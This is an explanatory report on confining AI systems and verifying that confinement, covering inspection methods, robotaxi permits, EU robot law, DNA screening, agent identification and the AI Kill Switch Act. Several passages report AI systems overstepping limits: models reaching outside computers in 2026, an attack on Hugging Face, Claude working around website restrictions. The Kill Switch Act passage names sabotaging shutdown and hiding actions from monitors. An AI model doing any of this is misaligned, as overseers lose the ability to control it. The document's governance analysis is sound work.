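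Xinhua's accounts of the meeting include Xi's general remark about human control but no military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two countries were clearer in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not binding either, but both governments included it in their official accounts, so neither could later deny having made it.

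An incident from the spring of 2026 suggests that a promise of human involvement may guarantee little. According to Huxiu, which relayed a CNN investigation, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it generated a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The account is second-hand and relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

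If the account is right, the chatbot was at level 2 and controlled nothing, and people made every decision that nearly led to the boarding. Bessent's pledge would have allowed all of it, as would a confinement rule that stopped at level 2. A human check also prevented the boarding, so human involvement was useful, but the check worked only because somebody had the time and knowledge to doubt the chatbot.

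#### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

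The conference works by consensus, so any one state can block a result. This makes a strong text unlikely, but the United States, Russia and China would all have accepted any text that emerged. The Pentagon's new command should begin operating more than a year before the experts' deadline, and by then its drones and training will be harder to change.

The rules could come close to confinement if they required a person to approve each target, because the AI could then recommend a strike but not carry it out. They could also allow a system to choose its own targets within an area and time set by a commander, which would leave it fully connected. An inspector would find it hard to tell these two kinds of weapon apart, since the difference may be a software setting. The rules would not cover factory robots, driverless taxis or online agents, because the conference deals only with weapons.

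## Whether a breach could be detected

A software setting can determine whether a drone picks its own targets, and settings also control what most other AI systems can reach. An inspector often can't tell from outside how a system is set, and its owner may not want to let the inspector in. Competitors will keep a confinement agreement only if they can catch cheating quickly.

A confinement rule is also hard to check because it forbids something. An inspector can prove a breach by finding one unauthorised connection, but has to rule out every possible one to prove compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this as an unequal burden of proof.

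The inspector's task depends on where the rule draws the line:

| Highest level allowed | What the inspector has to confirm | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed simulation | Nothing leaves except what researchers see | The building, its cables and its staff |
| 2. Humans read outputs | A person reads each answer and decides what to do | Network records and the customer's own software |
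| 3. Live data comes in | Requests for data only fetch it | Network records |
| 4. The system acts online | No machine takes orders from the system | The machines |

Some breaches would be easy to detect. If a rule allowed nothing above level 2, a company could not sell ticket-buying agents to the public without an inspector being able to buy one too, and a fleet of driverless taxis would be plainly visible. Companies make money from connected systems mostly by selling them, so many of the most profitable breaches would also be the most visible. Breaches whose benefits stay private would be harder to find, such as a developer letting its models run its own research. A customer could also buy answers at level 2 and have a program carry them out, and the developer might never know.

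### Chips, buildings and power

Most plans for checking compliance with AI agreements start with chips, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. They think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, though this is still a proposal.

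Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But it has matched just 15% of the total to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites.

Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip answers using a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such a system would take two to four years to set up and would be fairly imprecise. Engineers have since built a rudimentary version for the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip,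 and NVIDIA is developing its own, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

Location checks are barely intrusive and could expose chip smuggling, but they reveal almost nothing about confinement. A chip gives the same reply whether the model running on it is sealed off or browsing the web. The checks can also interfere with confinement because, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge, a chip needs at least limited internet access to reply. They think operators could restrict that access to the location check alone, but someone would then have to verify the restriction.

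Satellites are even less intrusive, because they need no permission from the country they observe. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

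Electricity records have a similar limit, and getting them requires the power company's help. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But they cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

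All of these methods are better suited to detecting breaches of a rule about training than breaches of a rule about connection. Developers train the largest models on huge numbers of chips, but a finished model may need only a few hundred to run, or even one. A connected agent could therefore run in a building that no one would pick out from satellite images.

### Why isolation is harder to prove than computing power

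An inspector can calculate the most computation a data centre could have done from the number of chips, their top speed and the hours they ran, without seeing any of its software. The power supply provides a second check.

Isolation has no such ceiling. An instruction to transfer money is a few hundred characters long, and sending it does not noticeably change a data centre's power draw. Even detailed power readings from inside the building do not reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing, according to Harack and colleagues. The amount of computing a company does therefore does not show whether its system is isolated. A company could prove that it had computed very little and still have connected its system to a bank.

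The network links are a better place to look. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to create a checkable record of everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. The operator fits a monitoring device to every cable that leads outside.
2. The device turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The inspector cannot read the traffic from the hash, but any change to the traffic would change it.
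3. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes. The operator has to submit the matching traffic to a secure facility, where software checks it against the rules without showing it to the inspector.

Each side can watch the other's part of the device through optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable without letting anyone alter it. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor the other supplied.

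The inspector can catch a company that regularly runs forbidden work by checking a random sample of its records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Sampling is less effective for enforcing confinement, because a single message can be a serious breach. If one record in a billion were false, the same 3,200 checks would have roughly a 1 in 300,000 chance of finding one. Software could examine all the traffic instead, but that would cost more.

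The device exists only as a design and a small software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would be moderately intrusive, since operators would have to store their traffic and accept outside equipment on every link.

The design also assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, which people would have to confirm by inspecting and guarding the building. Some information could still leak through permitted traffic. The device would make it hard to get results out of the data centre, but it would not directly prevent secret computing inside. This last limit matters less for a confinement rule than for a ban on training, because a system that computes in secret but sends nothing out is still confined.

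### Software, records and staff

A network record shows that a message left the building, but an inspector may also need to know which system sent it and with whose permission. Some AI chips have a secure area that hides code and data even from the chip's owner and can prove to an outsider which code is running. Proving what that code is used for is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks of how code is used are not yet possible unless the inspector sees the customer's code or data, though the technology is getting closer.

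Activity logs may be more useful for systems that act online. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that others besides the developers can hold these records. An inspector could use them to see whether an agent had sent an email or only drafted one. But a log covers only the system that writes it, so even a complete log of one agent can't show whether the company is running another.

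Even an honest company can overlook a breach in its own records, as Anthropic did for about three months in 2026. An inspector would probably start with less access and less knowledge of the systems.

Staff may know about a breach that isn't recorded in the logs. Engineers who give a model web access know they have done so, and they need no new technology to report it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware checks, and adds that companies' self-reports cannot replace outside oversight.

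Harack and colleagues think that states could fairly quickly set up checks that rely on staff, such as interviews, but that these checks are too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Interviews can reveal trade secrets, and an employee may be afraid to talk. Checks that rely on staff also work poorly for accidental breaches like Anthropic's, which nobody on the staff knew about.

### Two data centres and a shared set of checks

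Every method has gaps, so Harack and colleagues combine several. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power a given capability requires, and a treaty may have to cover secret military work. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

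Secrecy is the main political obstacle to detecting a breach. A state that lets inspectors look closely enough to confirm compliance may reveal military or commercial secrets to a rival. The United States and China have little trust in each other, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft as one source of tension.

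The Oxford plan would use two data centres to get around this. The first belongs to the company or state under inspection, and both sides examine its equipment before it is used. Cameras and other sensors then monitor the equipment for tampering. As the AI runs, the equipment produces fingerprints of the AI's code and data, which the inspecting side keeps. The second data centre is on neutral territory, and both sides examine it too. The inspected side sends the actual code and data there, encrypted. The neutral data centre checks that they match the fingerprints, runs the inspectors' tests on them, releases only the results, and deletes the rest.

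This works only if both sides trust the hardware. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine all of them without destroying the chip. Even if inspectors took one chip apart and found nothing wrong, they could not prove the next one was identical. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in simpler devices placed around the AI chips, such as in network equipment. Both sides could inspect these devices or manufacture them together. Engineers might build and install them within months, whereas a new security feature inside the chips would take several years to reach enough data centres.

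Inspectors could seal off equipment at several scales. The smallest practical unit is often a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. In an idea that Harack and colleagues call speculative, an army could put one or more pods in a shipping container, let both sides inspect it, and then move it to a secret location, where the other side would monitor it through a data link.

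A sealed unit also needs a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. This can be an air gap, meaning no remote link of any kind, equipment that records all traffic, enforced encryption with keys from both sides, or a combination of recording and encryption. An air gap is the closest to a sealed simulation, but Harack and colleagues write that it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped facility. Automated checks usually need a link to report their results, so verifying one would rely heavily on people visiting the site.

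Verification is also difficult at the other end of the scale, where AI systems use outside tools such as the internet. Harack and colleagues see "potentially unresolvable problems" there, because the tools can carry information in and out. The plan therefore fits level 2 best, where questions go in and answers come out. Even at that level, inspectors could confirm that an answer left the building but not that a person read it before acting on it. No civilian AI data centre is currently believed to be secure against a determined attack by a capable state, so every version of the plan would also need much better security than the industry has.

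On November 24, 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper draws on lessons from the two countries' past cooperation and discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. The claim that a data centre's AI is under control is too broad to check, but a narrower claim, such as that the data centre sent nothing to an outside address last week, can be checked.

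Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visiting inspectors would presumably count as oversight, digital fingerprints as proof, and secured chips or network devices as infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could work together on these tools closely enough that both would trust them. They say some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry.

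Some of that work has started. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the technical foundations at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May. The think tank IFP has recommended that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Neither government has publicly agreed to let the other inspect a data centre.

### Systems used only inside a company

Users and journalists can examine a product once it is on sale, but they can't see a system that a developer keeps for its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that such systems are often more powerful and less restricted than the ones customers use. They may have fewer safeguards and be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

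Regulators mostly learn what developers choose or are required to report. Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. California's law requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and nobody independent checks the summaries. New York's law requires developers to register, which gives the state a list of companies but not of their systems. A proposed federal law would let regulators demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because regulators can't oversee companies without information that they could compel only through oversight.

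American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. An AI developer could have a resident inspector too, and this may be the only reliable way to check internal systems in the near term. An inspector would learn less from a single visit, because companies can change internal systems continuously, without the numbered releases that customers expect. For example, an agent that had no web access in January might have it in March.

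Internal use also means the rule has to state whether its boundary runs around the company or the model. Suppose an agent rewrites a developer's software and trains its next model inside a building with no outside link. A monitoring device on the building's cables would detect no breach, yet the agent is changing things outside its sandbox, including systems the company will later sell. If the boundary runs around the model, inspectors need records of traffic between machines inside the data centre. Harack and colleagues think recording this traffic is feasible between pods but impractical between individual chips.

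### Open-weight models

An inspector can visit a developer, but once the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the people who run the copies have no duty to keep logs or admit inspectors. A small enough model runs on a single chip. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave such cards out of their analysis of chip tracking.

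Larger models are somewhat easier to control, because many users rent the necessary chips from cloud companies. A government could make those companies identify their customers and cut off anyone who broke the rule. But a user who owns a container's worth of chips doesn't need a cloud company, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

A developer can therefore confine an open-weight model only before publishing its weights. Testing the model in a sandbox and publishing it if it passes satisfies a rule that requires testing before release. Permanent confinement rules out publishing the weights, since no one can recall the copies. A government that wanted permanent confinement would have to forbid publication and persuade other governments to do the same, because a model published in one country is available in all of them.

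### A standard for the sandbox

Before anyone can detect a breach, the rule has to define what counts as a sandbox. Engineers use the word for anything from a locked-down program to a supervised road trial. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, who work at Fujitsu's European research laboratory, propose a common description with eight parts. One of their examples is a warehouse robot whose real gripper handles a load while a computer simulates the rest of the warehouse:

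| Part of the sandbox | In the warehouse test |
|---|---|
| System under test | The software that controls the robot |
| Environment | A simulated warehouse with a real gripper |
| Boundary | A separate network and a guarded work area |
| Inputs that testers can vary | Where objects lie, and delays in the signals |
| Monitors | Measurements of force and the timing of commands |
| Means of intervention | A relay that stops the robot if it presses too hard |
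| Records | The measurements, software version and gripper settings |
| Remaining risk | Contact with people, and delays that nobody tested |

Singh and colleagues then define fifteen dimensions for measuring the evidence that a sandbox produces. Which dimensions matter depends on the claim. Accurate force measurements are needed to support a claim that the robot will not crush a box, while a claim that an office agent cannot send email requires evidence about its network access.

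A weakest-link rule combines the measurements, so a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Suppose a company shows that its sandbox has an excellent boundary but has kept records of only a tenth of its tests. The company cannot claim that its system stayed confined in every test, because nobody can check the other nine tenths. An average would let the good boundary make up for the missing records.

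The framework also limits what a company can claim from each kind of test. A simulator can repeat a scenario thousands of times but cannot by itself show how a robot will behave in a real warehouse. A company can use a regulatory sandbox to show that it followed a supervised process, but not to prove that its technology is safe. A regulator who used these definitions could not easily mistake a legally permitted trial on the open internet for confinement.

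Singh and colleagues illustrate their method with four worked examples, a modest test of a standard meant to cover everything from cars to office agents. A government could still adopt the eight-part description quickly, because it requires mostly paperwork and gives an inspector specific statements to check. The government would then have to decide how strong the weakest evidence must be and who may refuse a connection when the evidence falls short.

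## Permits and access rules where AI acts on the world

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can run a driverless car on a public road, and the DMV can refuse to grant one. The DMV does not have to find out which models the company has on its computers or what data leaves its buildings, because it controls the point where the AI starts to act. Requiring a permit also shifts the burden of proof to the applicant, who has to show that connecting the AI to the real world is safe enough.

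### From the simulator to paid rides

Waymo has been through every stage of this process. It tested its software in simulation and on a closed track at a former air force base, then on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel who could take over. In October 2018 it became the first company to get a California permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

Paid rides need approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). On December 12, 2022, Waymo applied to offer driverless passenger service, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The commission approved the application in August 2023, nearly five years after the first driverless test permit. San Francisco challenged the decision in court and lost in 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse Its Discretion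 Issuing Driverless AV Deployment Permit*.

The California DMV adopted stricter regulations on April 28, 2026. The table shows what a company with ordinary cars now needs, based mainly on the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Stage | What the company needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and closed track | Tests in conditions as close as practicable to the intended roads, weather and hours | The company |
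| Road tests with a safety driver | $5 million in insurance or an equivalent; a list of cars and their software versions; a safety case | DMV |
| Road tests without a driver | 50,000 miles at the previous stage; a safety case; a plan for dealing with police and firefighters | DMV |
| Commercial deployment | 50,000 miles of driverless tests; a safety case; records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars | DMV |
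| Paid passenger rides | A passenger safety plan, then quarterly reports | CPUC |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can ask outside experts to review it.

Companies cannot charge fares during testing, so the main reward comes at the end of the permit process, and a company that skips a stage risks losing it. Nuro, which is preparing a taxi service with Uber, is partway through, with one permit to test cars without a driver and another to carry passengers for free with a safety driver on board. Five companies held both permits in 2026, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* (2026).

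The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete a 50,000-mile stage in 50 days. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. That is 2,750 times the 100,000 miles California requires in total. The required miles can reveal a bad system but can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver, so much depends on the safety case and on what the DMV does after it grants the permit.

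A company that wants to drive in a new area of California can support its updated safety case with simulated tests, but it must still complete 25,000 test miles on the intended roads. This is a sensible precaution given the reality gap.

### The suspension of Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

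Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed it video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again, asked for the rest of the recording and received it on October 13. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permit. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites two grounds: the cars might not respond safely to an injured pedestrian, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Police could impound any car that Cruise kept running under the suspended permit.

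Cruise stopped its driverless service in San Francisco that day. The order applied only in California, but within days Cruise had grounded its driverless fleet everywhere (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It never restarted the driverless service. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only reason.

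Federal and state fines over the incident came to only about $2.1 million. A company of that size could treat that as a business expense, but it could not earn fares without a permit. The DMV removed the company it considered unsafe, while its rival Waymo kept its permit and went on to dominate the market. In the race models, by contrast, the developer that takes fewer precautions gets ahead.

The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the operator. Although the crash happened on a public street, the DMV needed Cruise's own recording to learn what the car had done. Current rules require companies to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the movement Cruise left out happened after the collision.

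### What has changed since

The DMV now has a wider range of penalties. It can reduce a company's fleet, area or operating hours, or make it put safety drivers back in the cars. In August 2023, before the crash, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The new rules explicitly allow the DMV to impose such limits. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately, and the restriction stays in force while the company appeals.

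California police can now send a company a notice when one of its autonomous cars breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company must order its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

These intermediate penalties matter more as fleets grow, because a full suspension would now strand far more passengers. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. It was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026).

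Rules vary outside California. Texas required no special state permit for driverless cars until it passed a law in 2025. States are now writing rules for driverless trucks, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and litigation. California's new rules allow heavy trucks after 500,000 test miles at each stage. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that a truck drivers' union has promised to sue and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

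The federal government issues no comparable permit. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now plans to define the driving skills a driverless car needs and tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars. The agency wants more driverless cars on the road as well as safer ones. If the federal standards eventually override state rules, companies would have one set of rules nationwide, but California might lose its power to suspend those companies.

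NHTSA's main tool today is the recall. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, nearly its whole fleet, because the cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it prepared a fix. The company began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25. A single fault affected thousands of cars, but Waymo could repair them all without calling them into a garage. California can immediately suspend cars under an open recall of their driving software, which probably gave Waymo another reason to restrict them itself.

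### Robots in the European Union

European law controls robots mainly when somebody sells them or puts them into service. Manufacturers have to show that a machine meets safety requirements before applying the CE mark, and national authorities can order unsafe machines off the market. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, requires an independent assessment of machines whose safety functions rely on certain kinds of machine learning. For example, an outside body has to examine a robot that uses such machine learning to avoid hitting people. The manufacturer can often do the assessment itself if the robot uses machine learning only to choose which box to lift, and an ordinary sensor stops it when someone comes near.

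In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's further duties for "high-risk" systems, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight. It did this through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which were in force by late July according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and education, now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, they start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament wanted time to prepare standards, and its text also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems will qualify.

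The amendments moved machinery, including factory robots, to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead write the AI requirements into machinery law, in time for them to apply from August 2, 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. For about eighteen months before then, factory robots will have to meet the new machinery rules but not most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

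Robot makers do not have to complete a sequence of test miles like California's, and in most cases they need no permit that an authority could later suspend. This makes sense for a robot arm behind a fence, which only trained workers come near. A staged permit would be more suitable for a humanoid robot that a company wants to send into people's homes.

### Drones

Aviation authorities already consider how much of a flight the software controls. Flights in the EU's lightest category of drone rules need no advance authorisation, but the category excludes autonomous drones, meaning those that fly without a pilot able to intervene. An operator can still fly one under a stricter category, usually after the authority has approved a risk assessment.

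American rules for small commercial drones require a certified pilot, who normally has to keep the drone in sight and can fly only one at a time. Most drones also have to broadcast their identity and location, which police can use much like a number plate. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed allowing routine flights beyond the pilot's sight and placing most of the responsibility on the company operating the drones. If one person can supervise many drones, nobody has to steer each one, so the FAA has to judge the company's software and procedures instead of a pilot's skill.

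A hobbyist can evade these rules by building a drone that broadcasts nothing. The rules work best against businesses that need to fly openly every day, such as delivery companies, which would struggle to hide a thousand flights over a suburb.

### DNA orders and automated laboratories

To make an AI-designed protein, a laboratory usually needs the DNA that encodes it, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialist suppliers. Many of the large suppliers check each order against known dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. These checks apply to the order, so they work whether an AI agent placed it or a scientist copied the sequence from a chatbot. A driving permit covers only cars that drive themselves, but DNA screening can also catch dangerous designs from systems at level 2, where people read the outputs.

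The main weakness of screening DNA orders is that it has been largely voluntary. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 a new order called for revising that policy. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended enforcing the requirement instead of relying on suppliers' own statements. But a rule that depends on federal funding does not bind privately funded buyers, who can look for a supplier with looser checks. Some laboratories also own benchtop machines that make DNA, and those machines would need built-in screening.

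AI can make screening of DNA orders less reliable. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders had missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They worked with the suppliers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening therefore needs regular updates as design tools improve, and an order that passes is not necessarily safe.

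Automated laboratories could provide another check. Some companies let customers submit experiments over the internet for robots to carry out. The laboratory can verify the customer, refuse certain materials and have a scientist approve unusual requests. Companies have mostly made these decisions themselves, but American law requires any laboratory that handles certain listed pathogens to register with the government and submit its staff to security checks, even if an AI system designed the experiment. This rule covers only the listed pathogens, so an AI agent could order most ordinary experiments without government approval.

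### Agents on websites and in banks

Site owners cannot see whether a person or an AI agent is clicking. They have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to avoid, but a program can ignore it. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would at least identify an agent. The agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so site owners can verify who sent the request and allow, limit or block it. The internet company Cloudflare began supporting the standard in 2025.

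Identification works only if operators want their agents to be recognised. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent had presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Both companies had a commercial interest. Amazon, for example, earns money from advertisements that an agent may skip. Websites may also block agents that identify themselves and miss disguised ones, which would discourage operators from signing their requests. A signature shows who runs an agent but not whether the agent will follow a website's rules. Claude has a well-known operator and still worked around website restrictions.

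Payments are easier to control. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and an AI system cannot hold an account in its own name, so every account an agent uses belongs to a person or company. In 2025 Mastercard announced payment credentials tied to a particular agent, which let the bank see that an agent made the purchase and let the customer limit what the agent can buy. Visa introduced its own system for identifying shopping agents. European law normally requires two proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a password and a phone, though it exempts some small payments and lets customers authorise regular ones in advance.

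Card companies and banks have good reason to run these checks, because they often bear the cost of fraud. They want to confirm that the customer agreed to a purchase, and would process millions of purchases by agents if the customers had agreed. A regulator that wanted to keep agents at level 3, where they receive live information but do not act, could order banks to refuse payments started by agents. But many agents never pay for anything, and a bank would not notice if an agent deleted files or sent a thousand misleading emails.

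### Why machines are easier to control, and where permits fail

Driverless cars are easier to regulate than online agents because a company cannot run a large taxi service in secret. Its cars need number plates and insurance, passengers have to be able to find them, and a police officer can stop or impound one. The company also has a valuable permit to lose. Online agents have no equivalents of these unless websites or banks create them, and an operator can start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes.

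Permit rules for self-driving cars may not cover the most important change. California lists seven changes that require a new approval, including a new area, another vehicle model, and a maximum speed more than 15 miles an hour higher, but a new version of the driving software is not one of them. Waymo could replace the software in every car and keep the same permit, provided it added no function it had not disclosed.

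There is a good reason for this, since companies need to repair faults quickly, as Waymo did in June. A construction-zone fix should not have to wait for another 25,000 miles of tests. But after enough updates, the system on the road may have little in common with the one the DMV approved. A regulator could require companies to report each version and repeat a fixed set of tests before any major change. The EU's Machinery Regulation partly addresses the problem by requiring a new assessment after a digital change that the manufacturer had not planned and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The manufacturer can avoid the new assessment by planning for the change.

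A permit for machines also doesn't cover an AI system that acts through people. A navigation app can send thousands of licensed drivers down a quiet street, though no agency has approved its advice. A warehouse could replace its robots with workers who follow an AI system's instructions through headsets. The AI would formally be at level 2, even though it controlled much of what happened in the building. Only rules about the act, such as DNA screening or traffic law, would still apply.

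Permit systems usually exempt military use. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and civil drone permits do not restrict an army's drones in combat. The machines that could do the most harm are therefore largely outside these permit systems. A defence ministry could run a similar staged process, but the same government would both operate and regulate the machines, and it could waive a stage whenever it felt threatened.

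Permits can therefore govern most civilian machines at level 5, especially large ones that operate in public. At level 4 they can govern particular actions, such as payments and orders for dangerous materials, but not everything an agent does online. They control little at levels 1 to 3, where the AI takes no action that would need approval. They also suit only one of the three confinement rules, testing before release, because a staged permit is meant to let a system out once it passes its tests.

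Permits also depend on somebody intending to make the connection and applying for permission. In the 2026 incidents, AI models reached other organisations' computers although their developers had meant to keep them confined, so nobody had applied. To prevent such breaches, a law would have to apply to the developer's own computers.

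## Laws that would require companies to contain their systems

American and European laws on frontier developers mostly require them to publish plans and report accidents. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals more directly with a developer's control over its own systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

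### An off switch is not a sandbox

The bill covers AI systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the government counted each model as a separate system, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year and would not be covered until the following January. The Department of Homeland Security, which would run the scheme, would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap. As written, the bill also leaves out models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

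A covered company would have to be able to stop running the system, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. It would also have 15 days to report any "covered incident" it learned about. These incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.

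Once the department decides that such an incident has occurred, it can order the company to use any of these controls, in proportion to the danger. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime, and it can challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Officials check compliance through audits or visits.

These measures do not confine an AI, since a company could connect its AI to bank accounts and factory robots (levels 4 and 5) and still comply as long as it could switch the AI off. The emergency power begins only after an incident, and a shutdown does not recover money that an agent has already sent. Somebody also has to notice the problem, which took Anthropic about three months in 2026. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies.

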